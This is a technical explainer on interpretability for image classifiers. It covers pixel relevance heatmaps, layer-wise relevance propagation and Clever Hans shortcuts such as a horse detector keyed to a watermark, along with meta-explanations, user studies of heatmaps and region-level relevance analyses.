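# Meta-explanations: from pixel heatmaps to human-level concepts of what an image model does

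## What is a relevance heatmap, and what is a meta-explanation?

A relevance heatmap is a map of an image that scores each pixel for its contribution to one output of an image model, such as the model's score for "horse". A meta-explanation uses many such maps, or measurements from inside the model, to describe what the model does in more abstract terms, for example that it finds horses by their riders or by the hurdles they jump. Both belong to explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to work out how trained models arrive at their outputs. A good first example comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs with twenty object classes.

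In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared two models on this benchmark. One was a Fisher vector classifier, which computes descriptors of edges and texture at many points in an image, then records in one long vector how those descriptors collectively deviate from a set of visual prototypes. A linear model turns the vector into a score for each class. The other was a deep neural network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and then fine-tuned (trained further) on PASCAL VOC pictures.

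The Fisher vector classifier and the network performed almost equally well on horses, with average precisions of 80.45 and 81.60 percent. (Average precision measures how well a model's scores rank images that contain the class above those that do not; 100 percent is a perfect ranking.) The gap was wide for other classes, such as sheep, where the Fisher vector classifier reached 49.58 percent and the network 74.04. But for detecting horses, these results alone gave little reason to prefer either model.

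In the heatmaps, the network's relevance lay on the horse, while almost all of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay in the bottom-left corner of the picture, where there was a copyright watermark. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, returned to the same two models and found similar watermarks in about a fifth of the benchmark's horse images. The pictures came from the photo site Flickr, where horse pictures very often carried such a mark, according to Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. For years, neither the organisers of the PASCAL VOC competition nor its entrants noticed the watermarks.

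A heatmap is only a hypothesis about what a model uses, so Lapuschkin and colleagues tested it by editing images. When they removed the watermark from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. They also placed a sports car on a green meadow. The horse detector correctly rejected this picture, but accepted it as a horse once they pasted in the watermark. This second edit is more convincing because deleting part of an image can change a model's output for many reasons, whereas here the only change was the addition of one small mark.

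These are demonstrations on individual images, and the watermark cannot explain the classifier's decisions on the four fifths of horse pictures that lack it. Many of those pictures came from show-jumping events, where Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the classifier used the hurdles. It similarly detected boats by the water at the bottom of the picture. When given a picture of a shipwreck on dry land, it found strong evidence against "boat" and labelled the picture "aeroplane".

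Researchers call this a Clever Hans strategy, when a model gives right answers by using a cue that only happens to accompany the class. Clever Hans was a horse that could supposedly count and caused a scientific sensation around 1900. According to Samek and Müller, Hans could not do arithmetic, but in about 90 percent of cases he could get the answer from the questioner's reactions. A test set will not expose such a strategy if its pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, because they contain the cue too.

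Deep networks can make the same kind of mistake. The network in this comparison was pretrained on ImageNet, whose labels include "zebra" and "sorrel" (a type of horse), so it already had usable horse features before it was trained on the watermarked PASCAL VOC images. Samek and Müller mention another deep network that had never learned dumbbells as separate objects and associated them with the arm that lifts them. The problem persists. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review from January 2026, lists medical imaging models that pick up on hospital identifiers and scanner properties, and language models that exploit patterns in the prompt.

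### From pixels to a score, and back again

An image enters a network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. The network processes them in layers. Each unit, or neuron, in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. In a convolutional network, the standard design for images in the 2010s, the neurons form channels. A channel is one feature detector that the network applies at every position, so its output is a map of where in the image the feature occurs. Early channels respond to features such as edges, and later layers combine these into corners, shapes and eventually whole objects. The last layer has one neuron per class (twenty in the fine-tuned PASCAL VOC network), and the value of the "horse" neuron is the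 horse score.

That score is a single number that doesn't show which pixels produced it. An attribution method is any procedure that assigns each pixel a share of the score. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) benchmarked thirteen of the many existing methods, grouped into four families. Some use gradients, some weight the network's late feature maps, some use the attention patterns of newer networks, and some cover or alter parts of the image and record how the output changes.

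The families measure different things. A gradient measures how the score would change if a pixel changed slightly, not how much the pixel contributed to the current score. Lapuschkin and colleagues saw this difference in a network that played the Atari game Breakout. Their gradient maps highlighted the area around the ball more than the ball itself, presumably because moving the ball there would have changed the expected score most.

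Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) aims at the contribution. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The method starts with the class score, treats it as a quantity of "relevance" sitting on the output neuron, and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each of them contributed. In symbols, input neuron *i* receives

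$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of a neuron *j* in the layer above and $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of *i* to *j*, in the simplest case the activation of *i* times the weight of the connection.

Take a neuron with relevance 10 and two inputs that contributed 3 and 1. The contributions sum to 4, so the first input gets three quarters of the relevance, 7.5, and the second gets one quarter, 2.5. An input that feeds several neurons adds up what it receives from each. Nothing appears or disappears along the way, and if every layer keeps to this, the pixel scores at the end sum to the class score:

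$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

This conservation property is the main attraction of LRP, because it makes each pixel's score a portion of the prediction, in the same units, rather than just a rank.

Contributions can also be negative. If the inputs are 3 and −1, their sum is 2, and the rule passes back 15 and −5, which still add up to 10. Negative relevance marks evidence against the class. In the Fisher vector maps for "boat", sailing boats received negative relevance because they hid the water.

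The rule produces extreme values when contributions nearly cancel. Inputs of 3 and −2.9 sum to 0.1, and the rule would pass back 300 and −290. The usual fix is to add a small constant, written ε, to the size of the denominator. With ε = 1, the same neuron passes back about 27 and −26, but these total roughly 0.9 instead of 10, so relevance is no longer conserved. Bach, Montavon and colleagues used ε = 100 for their Fisher vector heatmaps and acknowledged that this violates the conservation principle. They kept it because these maps did best in a test that scrambled image regions in order of relevance and tracked how fast the score fell. The maps that exposed the watermark are therefore not an exact breakdown of the horse score. This weakens any claim about exactly how much of the score came from the corner, but it barely affects the main finding, because the editing test did not depend on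 the heatmap adding up to the score.

Conservation alone does not make a map meaningful. Bach, Binder and colleagues gave the counterexample of sharing out the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution, ignoring signs. The total would be right, but every pixel would count in favour of a positive prediction, even if it was evidence against it. They defined LRP as a set of constraints that several rules can satisfy, and practitioners choose different rules for different models and layers. For the fine-tuned network, for instance, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately. An image's LRP heatmap therefore depends on the rules chosen.

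LRP has also had to be adapted to vision transformers, which many current image models use. These cut the picture into patches and exchange information between them through a mechanism called attention. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, report that classic LRP cannot run on several of these designs. When they extended existing transformer rules to five designs in the obvious way, relevance either fell to zero deep in the network or grew several times over. The resulting maps still peaked on the right object, so the fault could not be seen by looking at them. Their own method restores conservation on most of the designs they tested by assigning one rule to each of the four basic operations that make up the attention mechanisms. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues also report in their benchmark that rankings of attribution methods on convolutional networks do not reliably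 carry over to transformers.

### From one prediction to the whole model

A heatmap is a local explanation, which means it explains one prediction on one image. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many inputs. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) points out that local methods show where the important features are in an image but not what they represent. It adds that global methods identify the features a model has learned, without showing which ones it used for a particular image.

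The simplest way to get from individual heatmaps to a meta-explanation is to average them. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this for all horse images. The Fisher vector classifier's average heatmap had its relevance along the bottom and in the bottom-left corner, which suggested that the classifier used the watermark regularly, not just in one photograph. Averaging works here because the watermark tends to be in the same place. Riders and hurdles appear in different places in different images, so averaging blurs them. It also combines images in which the classifier used the watermark with images in which it used something else.

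In their 2019 overview, Samek and Müller named several limitations of heatmaps. One is that heatmaps don't show how pixels relate to each other, so a reader can't tell whether two regions mattered separately or only in combination. Another is their "low abstraction level", meaning that they mark pixels as important without connecting them to the objects or the scene in the picture. A person has to make that connection, which Samek and Müller warned is difficult and error-prone. They called for meta-explanations, which would aggregate the evidence from low-level heatmaps and explain the model's behaviour at a level closer to human understanding.

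They listed two early kinds of meta-explanation. The first clusters the heatmaps of many images, with each cluster representing a strategy the model uses. On the horse images, this separated the pictures where the classifier used the rider from those where it used the watermark, among other groups. The second measures which human concepts the units inside a network respond to, or how much a concept chosen by the user matters for a prediction.

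The two fit together less neatly than the shared name suggests. Clustering matches the definition word for word, since it takes heatmaps in and gives patterns of behaviour out. Measuring concepts inside a network need not involve heatmaps at all, and elsewhere in the same overview Samek and Müller file it under a separate heading, as explaining "learned representations". When Samek (2019) gave a talk titled *Meta-Explanations, Interpretable Clustering & Other Recent Developments* in Seoul that November, the slides under "Meta-Explanations" covered only clustering. (The word has other uses too: Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas (2022), in *Truthful Meta-Explanations for Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, apply it to combining several attribution methods on a single prediction, and the "meta-attributions" of Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability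 and Meta-Attributions*, measure how one feature affects the attribution of another.)

Still, it is useful to group both kinds of meta-explanation together because each makes up for a weakness in the other. Clustering starts from the model's actual predictions and can reveal a strategy that nobody thought to look for, but it outputs only groups of similar heatmaps, so a person still has to look through them and recognise, for example, a watermark. Concept measurement provides names, but only for concepts that somebody has already listed, and before 2015 nobody would have listed "copyright watermark" as something a model might use to recognise a horse.

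## Why does a heatmap not say which object or scene mattered?

The watermark was easy to identify from a heatmap because anyone who looked in the correct corner could read it. Most things a model might use are harder to identify from pixel scores. This is partly because the scores leave out information that viewers can't recover by looking more carefully, and partly because viewers misread the information that is there.

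### The same pixels can count for different reasons

A heatmap shows where the important pixels are, but not what the model recognised there. Achtibat and colleagues illustrate this with a network that labelled a photograph "northern flicker", a kind of woodpecker. Most of the relevance lay on the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe. The network could have used the colour of these markings, their shape, or both, and the heatmap is consistent with all three. Heatmaps of other birds don't help much, because almost all of them highlight the head or upper body, whatever the species.

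Something similar happened with a network that guesses people's ages. The heatmaps for a small child, a young adult and a person over sixty all centred on the eyes, so a viewer with only the maps would have concluded that the eyes mattered each time. Further analysis suggested that the network had used the child's large irises, the amount of white showing in the young adult's eyes, and the older person's wrinkles.

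People and networks can also use the same region differently. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which both had to tell animals from other things when shown only some of an image's important features. A standard vision transformer was less efficient than people at turning those features into correct answers. Agreement about which regions matter is therefore weak evidence that a model recognises things the way a person does.

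Sometimes people can barely see the cue a model uses. In *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations*, Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars (2021) built a set of 20,000 face photographs and altered half of them. They dimmed rows of pixels by ten percent in a regular pattern, which is hard for people to see, and pasted a small white square at a random position. A transformer learned to separate the altered faces from the unaltered ones perfectly. Its heatmap, built from the model's attention patterns, spread over large parts of the face and background and had almost no overlap with the square. A viewer would probably have concluded that the model used the face. When Wang and colleagues smoothed out the fine pattern before training, the heatmap moved to the white square, and accuracy was still 99.8 percent.

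This was an artificial dataset, but the same thing can happen with detectors of computer-generated faces. Generated faces differ from photographs in their finest detail, and a network can use that difference to tell them apart. The heatmap then marks a cheek or a forehead where a person sees nothing wrong.

### Concepts that overlap

Suppose that a model recognises sheep partly by the green cast of a meadow and partly by the texture of the grass. Both are properties of the same pixels. Inside the network they may pass through different channels, but LRP adds up everything that arrives at a pixel:

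$$R_p = \sum_c R_{p,c}$$

Here $R_{p,c}$ is the relevance that reaches pixel *p* through channel *c* of some chosen layer. A pixel with a score of 4 may have received 3 from colour and 1 from texture, 1 from colour and 3 from texture, or 6 from colour and −2 from texture, in which case the texture counted against "sheep". In all three cases, the heatmap shows only the total of 4. Achtibat and colleagues describe an ordinary heatmap as a superposition of many processes inside the model.

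Covering up the meadow would remove its colour and texture together, so it would not show which of them mattered. An experimenter would have to change one and keep the other, for example by turning the grass brown without blurring it. But they would have to suspect that colour and texture play separate roles before they could think of that test, and nothing in the map would give them reason to.

Some concepts don't correspond to any single region of an image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, considers a model that scores how likely it is that a photograph shows a doctor. A user might want to know whether it mattered that the person in the picture was a woman. Information about the person's gender can be spread over the whole image, in the face, hair, clothes and posture, and all of those pixels carry other information as well, so no patch of the heatmap shows whether gender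 mattered.

A heatmap requested for a named concept can also mislead. Vision-language models such as CLIP turn an image and a piece of text into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, and score how well they match, so a user can request a heatmap for any word. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) shows that these maps often light up for things that are not in the image. In a photograph of a horse and a dog, for instance, standard methods also produced bright areas for "sheep".

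Their explanation is that related words have embeddings that point in similar directions. Take an image that contains an object of class *A* and a map for an absent class *B*. If the attribution method is linear in the text embedding, then

$$V_B = \cos(\theta)\,V_A + V_{\text{rest}}$$

where $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the two maps, θ is the angle between the two text embeddings, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ comes from the part of *B*'s embedding that *A* does not share. Across all pairs of the 1,000 ImageNet class names, the cosine averaged 0.59 and never reached zero. On average, then, more than half of the map for the right word reappears in the map for a wrong one, although the remaining term can add to it or partly cancel it.

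How much a heatmap depends on the class named in the text varies a lot between methods. With one method on SigLIP, maps for the correct class overlapped the annotated object by 37.66 percent and maps for absent classes by 36.65 percent, so changing the class name made little difference. With another method on CLIP, the figures were 58.66 and 40.88 percent. Bilgiç and colleagues reduce the problem by removing from the text embedding whatever it shares with a list of related words, but this does not fully separate maps for correct classes from maps for absent ones.

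### Scores for parts, not for combinations

Samek and Müller call the information in a heatmap "first-order" because it scores inputs individually rather than in pairs or groups. A small example shows what this leaves out. Let $x_1$ stand for a rider and $x_2$ for a horse, with the value 1 if that part of the picture is visible and 0 if it is covered. One model computes $x_1 + x_2$ and another computes $2x_1x_2$. Both models output 2 when both parts are visible.

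Shapley values are a standard way to divide such an output. An input's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across all possible orders of switching the inputs on from a baseline. Here the baseline is 0, with both parts covered. In the first model, the rider adds 1 whether it comes first or second. In the second model, it adds nothing if it comes first, because the horse is still covered and the product is zero, and it adds 2 if it comes second, so its average is also 1. The same holds for the horse, so both models would produce identical heatmaps, with a Shapley value of 1 for each part.

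If the rider disappears, the first model's output falls to 1 and the second's falls to 0. A third model, which computes $2\max(x_1, x_2)$, also has Shapley values of 1 and 1, since whichever part comes first adds 2 and the other adds nothing, but its output stays the same when the rider disappears.

| Model | Output with both visible | Shapley values | Output without the rider |
|---|---|---|---|
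| $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| $2x_1x_2$ | 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| $2\max(x_1, x_2)$ | 2 | 1 and 1 | 2 |

In the first model the rider and the horse count separately, in the second they count only when both are present, and in the third either one is enough. The models recognise a riding scene in three different ways, and the heatmap does not show which one a model uses.

The calculation is correct in all three cases, but the heatmap has too few scores to contain the answer. Two regions can be visible or covered in four combinations, and twenty regions in more than a million, but a heatmap of twenty regions has only twenty scores. Other attribution methods may divide the output differently, but they have the same limit if they give each region one score.

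This matters most for scenes. Offices and dining rooms both contain tables and chairs, and people tell them apart largely by how the objects go together, unlike a lighthouse, which is one object in one place. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023) tested how well people could recognise objects, rooms and landscapes from the most important 5 percent of an image, with the rest blacked out. In their first experiment, 24 participants saw a label such as "desert" and then decided whether the visible fragment matched it.

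The fragments came from two attribution methods, among other sources. Grad-CAM weights the network's late feature maps and tends to mark broad areas, while XRAI first cuts the image into segments and then scores each one. People took 1,210 milliseconds to recognise fragments of rooms with XRAI and 938 with Grad-CAM, and 1,141 and 987 for landscapes. Speed did not differ reliably for lighthouses and windmills, but over the whole series of experiments XRAI was easier to read for objects. Recognition speed doesn't measure how well people understand the network, but these results do mean that a method that gives readable maps of objects may give poor ones of scenes.

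### One picture at a time

A single heatmap can't show whether a model generally relies on a particular cue. The watermark appears in about a fifth of the horse pictures, so someone who inspected the heatmaps of ten randomly chosen ones would have about an 11 percent chance (0.8 to the tenth power) of never seeing it. If a cue appears in only 1 percent of pictures, someone who inspected a hundred heatmaps would still have a 37 percent chance of missing it.

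The opposite mistake is to find a fault in a few maps and assume it explains the model. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Romy Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps, some of which covered professional AI developers. Developers who had found an apparent problem in a few examples tended to stop looking for others. They could also be left unsure whether the problem affected the whole dataset and, if it did, what to do about it.

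People also tended to assume from individual predictions that the features a model used when it was right were relevant and those it used when it was wrong were irrelevant. This is unsound because a model can be right while relying on an irrelevant feature, as it does in Clever Hans strategies like the watermark.

### What people make of heatmaps

Viewers have to fill these gaps themselves, and several experiments have measured how often they get it right.

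*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced TCAV, a method for testing whether a chosen concept matters to a network. It included an early experiment with pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption at the bottom. In one training set the caption always matched the picture, and in others a random word replaced it some or all of the time. A network could therefore learn to use the picture, the caption, or both. The researchers tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out which they used. For cabs, the networks relied mainly on the picture, however reliable the captions had been in training.

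Fifty people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then looked at heatmaps from two of the networks. In each task they saw four images with their heatmaps and rated how important the picture and the caption had been to the model, and how confident they were. They correctly judged which had mattered more 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The study used two types of heatmap, and whenever one type led people to the right answer, the other did not.

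Heatmaps did poorly here, but the experiment does not cleanly test whether people can name concepts. The captions had their own strip at the bottom of the image, so in principle a good map of where the relevance was would have been enough. Some maps may have been noisy or wrong, and the experiment cannot separate that from participants misreading them. It was also small, with only three classes.

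Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger test with 1,150 participants. They reasoned that a person who understands a model should be able to predict its answers on new images. Participants completed three rounds of five training images followed by seven test images. In training they saw the model's prediction and, depending on their group, a heatmap. In the test they saw only the images, so a map could not give away the answer. The researchers scored each of six attribution methods by dividing the accuracy of participants who had trained with its heatmaps by the accuracy of those who had trained without any. A score of 1 means the maps made no difference.

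In the first of three tasks, a model that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves used the background instead, such as snow or grass. Heatmaps helped. By the last round, people who had trained with Grad-CAM maps predicted the model's output correctly 84.1 percent of the time, against 62.9 percent for those without maps, and Grad-CAM's overall score was 1.34. In the second task, participants had to work out how a model distinguished two plant families by their leaves. The benefit was smaller, with scores between 1.05 and 1.13, and statistically reliable for three of the six methods.

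The third task used the kit fox and the red fox, which an ImageNet model often confused. None of the six methods helped, with scores from 0.90 to 1.00. Half of the predictions participants saw were wrong, but this was also true of the husky task, so the model's errors alone do not explain the difference.

Colin and colleagues suspected that heatmaps fell short because they don't show what the model responded to within the highlighted region. If a heatmap marks a fox's ear, the viewer still doesn't know whether the model responded to a pointed ear, a broad one, or something else about it. To test this, they measured automatically how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The more similar the regions were, the less the heatmaps helped, and the foxes were the most extreme case. Snow and grass, by contrast, are easy to tell apart once someone knows to look at the background.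 The pattern fits their explanation well, but it is a correlation across only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

A more practical question for a model's user is often whether to believe a particular prediction. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) studied this with 950 participants in 19 studies, covering heatmaps and other kinds of explanation. In one type of task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they accepted 72.4 percent of the correct predictions, but also 67.2 percent of the wrong ones. For everyday ImageNet classes, the figures were 70.8 and 55.2 percent.

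In another task, participants saw four heatmaps of the same image, one for each of four possible classes, and had to choose the map for the correct class. Kim and colleagues left out the class names so that participants could not answer from what they already knew. With Grad-CAM on birds, participants chose correctly 71.2 percent of the time when the model was right, but only 26.4 percent when it was wrong, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing.

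On those same wrong predictions, however, people answered correctly 53.6 percent of the time when asked which class the model had chosen. So the maps carried some information about the model's choice, but they did not help people notice that it was mistaken, which is when a user most needs help. Each study had only 50 participants, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The participants were also not bird experts, and an ornithologist might do better, especially with the species names.

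Results in the wider literature are just as mixed. In Müller's review, 47 studies compared heatmaps with no explanation. Just over 55 percent found some benefit, 70 percent found no effect in at least one condition, and 30 percent found some harm. (The figures overlap because one study can report several outcomes.) In one study, medical experts who saw heatmaps diagnosed disease in healthy patients more often. Müller cautions that these totals do not reflect how large or consistent the effects were. The kind of task mattered more than the choice of attribution method. Heatmaps generally did not help people classify images, whether easy or difficult, and did not help them understand why a model confused similar classes.

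Most of the more recent studies address different questions. Bilgiç and colleagues came closest to testing naming. They showed 200 participants heatmaps of images with at least two different objects and asked which class the model was focusing on. Participants answered more accurately, and trusted the maps more, when the researchers had first removed the overlap between related words. At least some of the errors with ordinary maps therefore come from the maps and not from careless reading. *VisionLogic* (2025) tested concept-based explanations with a design much like that of Colin and colleagues, in which participants study explanations and then predict the model's answers without them.

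Other studies collect opinions, such as *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), in which 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated whether heatmaps gave them enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the model's answer. Such ratings are useful for comparing how maps look, but they are a poor substitute for measuring performance. Müller's review found that heatmaps often raise people's trust in a model without making them any better at the task. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), most tests of attribution methods involve no human participants, and tests with experts doing their real work are rare.

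Viewers can also be mistaken about what a map is meant to explain. Samek and Müller point out that one can ask why a model chose "car", or why it chose "car" rather than "truck". A map for the first question might highlight the wheels, which a truck also has, while a map for the second might highlight the shape of the roof. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) argues that users may misinterpret heatmaps when they and the map's designers have different questions in mind. A caption stating the question would fix this problem, but the viewer still would not know which property of the wheels mattered.

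### When a plain heatmap is enough

Plain heatmaps have still helped people find real faults, including the watermark. In Müller's review, they helped most consistently when people were looking for bugs or biases. Professional developers said in interviews that they used heatmaps to form and then test ideas about which features a model relied on. In two other studies, people with heatmaps were less likely to recommend a biased model for sale and more likely to recommend a sound one, although they did not reject the biased model completely.

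People can also learn where to look from heatmaps. Novices learning to tell similar categories apart did better on a later test if they saw heatmaps during training. One type of heatmap helped experienced chess players choose their moves, but two other types made them play worse by marking too many squares or too few. In these cases, people mostly needed to know the location and could work out the rest themselves.

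The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) adds a white marker of 5 by 5 pixels to the top-left corner of every automobile picture in a training set and leaves the cat pictures alone. On test pictures with the marker, the brightest point of a gradient-based heatmap fell on the marker 96 percent of the time, and that of Grad-CAM 100 percent. A heatmap is enough here because the marker has its own place, a person can recognise it at a glance, and nothing else in that corner is likely to matter. The conclusion is also easy to check by adding the marker to a cat picture.

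Even so, a viewer can identify the marker from a heatmap only if the marker is in the picture. On test pictures without the marker, the heatmap's peak still fell in the corner 92 percent of the time with Grad-CAM, but only 56 percent with the gradient-based method. Someone who saw only those pictures would often find a bright patch over ordinary background and would have to guess what the model had learned to detect there.

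## How can pixel relevance be added up over objects?

The simplest way to connect a heatmap to things a person can name is to outline those things and add up the relevance inside each outline. If a region $\mathcal{P}$ covers the rider, the rider's relevance is

$$R_{\mathcal{P}} = \sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} R_p$$

Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that conservation still holds after this step, so the regions' totals sum to the model's score if the regions cover the whole image without overlapping. The hard part is outlining the objects. Some datasets come with boxes around them, and a video game has only a few objects in predictable places. For other images, researchers now use segmentation models, which divide a picture into regions automatically.

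### Inside and outside the box

PASCAL VOC comes with a rectangular box around each object. Bach and colleagues used these boxes to measure how much their two classifiers relied on context, meaning everything in the picture except the object. Their outside-inside relevance ratio is

$$\mu = \frac{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{out}}|} \sum_{q \in P_{\text{out}}} R_q}{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{in}}|} \sum_{p \in P_{\text{in}}} R_p}$$

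where $P_{\text{out}}$ and $P_{\text{in}}$ are the pixels outside and inside the box, $|P|$ is the number of pixels in a set, and the relevance is positive relevance, the evidence for the class. A ratio of 1 means that background pixels count as much, on average, as pixels in the box.

Suppose that 2,000 pixels inside the box hold a total relevance of 6 and 8,000 pixels outside hold 4. The means are 0.003 inside and 0.0005 outside, and the ratio of outside to inside, about 0.17, suggests that the model concentrates on the object even though 40 percent of the relevance lies outside the box. The ratio compares a typical background pixel with a typical object pixel, while the percentage measures how much of the evidence came from the surroundings. The difference matters more for small objects. If the box covered only 2 percent of the picture, a ratio of 0.17 would mean that 89 percent of the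 relevance lay outside it.

The Fisher vector classifier generally had higher ratios than the deep network. Its ratios were especially high for boats and aeroplanes, where water and sky are good clues. It also used a lot of context for chairs, dining tables, potted plants and sofas, which tend to appear in the same kinds of room. It used little context for bicycles, cars and motorbikes. Bach and colleagues explain that all three appear in streets, so a street doesn't help to tell them apart.

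The network's lowest ratios were for aeroplanes, birds, sheep, dogs, cars, cats and television monitors. It beat the Fisher vector classifier on all seven, by 5 percentage points of average precision for cars and up to 35 for birds. Bach and colleagues conclude that the Fisher vector classifier uses context to make up for its weaker recognition of objects. That explanation fits most classes, but not sheep, for which the Fisher vector classifier used little context and still scored 24 points lower than the network.

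A low ratio does not prove that a model recognises the object. For sheep, the Fisher vector classifier used the texture of the wool, which lies inside the box, and ignored the animal's shape. The network mostly used the outline. Boxes also add error, because a box around an aeroplane climbing at an angle contains a lot of sky, and relevance on that sky counts as relevance on the aeroplane.

The ratio also doesn't distinguish between kinds of background. In the example above, it would be 0.17 whether the 4 units outside the box were spread over a meadow or concentrated on a watermark of 100 pixels. If the watermark had its own region, its mean relevance would be 0.04 per pixel, thirteen times the mean inside the box, so it would be hard to overlook.

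### Following objects through training

Lapuschkin and colleagues gave each object its own region in their study of the Atari game Breakout. The player moves a paddle to keep a ball bouncing against a wall of bricks, and scores by destroying them. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball gets above it and keeps hitting the most valuable bricks. To find out when a network picks this up, they measured each object's relative relevance:

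$$r = \frac{R_{\mathcal{P}} / R_{\text{all}}}{A_{\mathcal{P}} / A_{\text{all}}}$$

Here $R_{\mathcal{P}}$ and $A_{\mathcal{P}}$ are the object's relevance and its area in pixels, and $R_{\text{all}}$ and $A_{\text{all}}$ are the same quantities for the whole frame. The ratio *r* is the object's share of the relevance divided by its share of the area. In the earlier example, the box holds 60 percent of the relevance on 20 percent of the area, so *r* is 3. For the background *r* is 0.5, and dividing 0.5 by 3 gives the outside-inside ratio again. Dividing by the total relevance matters because networks predict higher rewards as they improve, which gives them more relevance to distribute, so the raw figures could rise for every object at once.

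The researchers trained a network six times and saved 200 snapshots from each run, one per epoch of 100,000 updates. They then had a fully trained network play 2,000 frames and gave every snapshot the same selection of these frames. The paper's text describes 500 frames from early in the game and 500 from late, while the captions mention 500 states. Using the same frames made the snapshots comparable and showed how a network responded to a tunnel before it was good enough to dig one.

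Relevance on the ball rose first, followed a few epochs later by relevance on the paddle. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute this order to difficulty: the ball's position directly signals a coming gain or loss, whereas the paddle affects the score only through later frames. Relevance on the tunnel rose last, after roughly 40 epochs according to the text and 50 according to the caption, and levelled off at about epoch 80. A smaller network, with fewer layers for combining features into a decision, focused on the ball and paddle very early but never on the tunnel, and it returned only three balls out of four.

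Gradient maps of the same networks gave the tunnel no weight in any of the six runs, so someone using only those maps would have missed the change in strategy. But some of the contrast comes from how the researchers set up LRP. A tunnel's pixels are black, so they have the value 0 and would normally receive no relevance. The researchers therefore chose a rule for the lowest layer that divides relevance according to the squared weights and ignores the pixel values. Each feature detector in that layer covers 8 by 8 pixels, so under this rule a tunnel can also receive relevance from a detector that responds to the bricks beside it.

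Relevance on a tunnel doesn't show that a network recognises tunnels. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) used a version of Breakout in which they could move the objects. If their agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the bright area in its heatmaps should have followed the tunnel. Instead, the tunnel became less bright when they shifted the wall to the left and brighter when they shifted it to the right. Mirroring the whole scene did not preserve the pattern.

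This does not refute the earlier result, because they studied a different agent and did not use LRP. But Lapuschkin and colleagues counted tunnels only in the outermost columns of the wall, so their curve can't separate a response to tunnels from a response to the wall's edges.

In a second game, Amidar, Atrey and colleagues averaged the heatmap over a box around the displayed score. The box was often as bright as the player's own figure. When they altered the displayed score, the agent played worse, and how much worse depended on the alteration, but the brightness of the box hardly changed. A region's total can therefore stay the same while its effect on behaviour varies a great deal. Researchers seldom run such checks. Of 46 claims about game-playing agents that rested on heatmaps, Atrey and colleagues found experimental support for three.

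### Regions without boxes

Most photographs don't come with boxes around their objects, so *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019), which gave readable maps of objects in the recognition experiments, finds its own regions. It divides the image into segments whose borders tend to follow visible edges. It does this six times, from fine to coarse, so that the result does not depend on a single segmentation.

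The pixel scores come from Integrated Gradients. This attribution method starts from an empty image called the baseline, blends it gradually into the real one and collects the gradients along the way:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model's output, $x_i$ is the value of pixel *i*, and $x'_i$ is its value in the baseline. If the baseline is black, the first factor is zero for every black pixel. In a picture of a black beetle, the beetle's dark centre therefore gets no relevance, while the bright background does. XRAI avoids this by using both a black and a white baseline, since a pixel that is close to one is far from the other. It then repeatedly picks the segment that adds the most relevance per unit of area, and ranks the segments in the order it picks them.

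Region totals can be more reliable than the pixel scores they sum. Kapishnikov and colleagues built a model with two input pixels whose output peaks when both equal 127 and drops sharply if either changes. Both pixels matter equally at the peak, but Integrated Gradients sometimes gave one of them a score of zero, because its scores also depend on how the model behaves far from the peak. The two scores still always added up to 1. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the pixel scores for "cat" were a mix of positive and negative values, but their total was positive over the cat and negative over the dog.

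The same cancelling can hide an object that affects the model's output. If a boat's hull contributes 5 and its sails contribute −5, the boat's total is 0, the same as for a patch of sky that contributes nothing. Reporting the positive and negative totals separately would prevent this.

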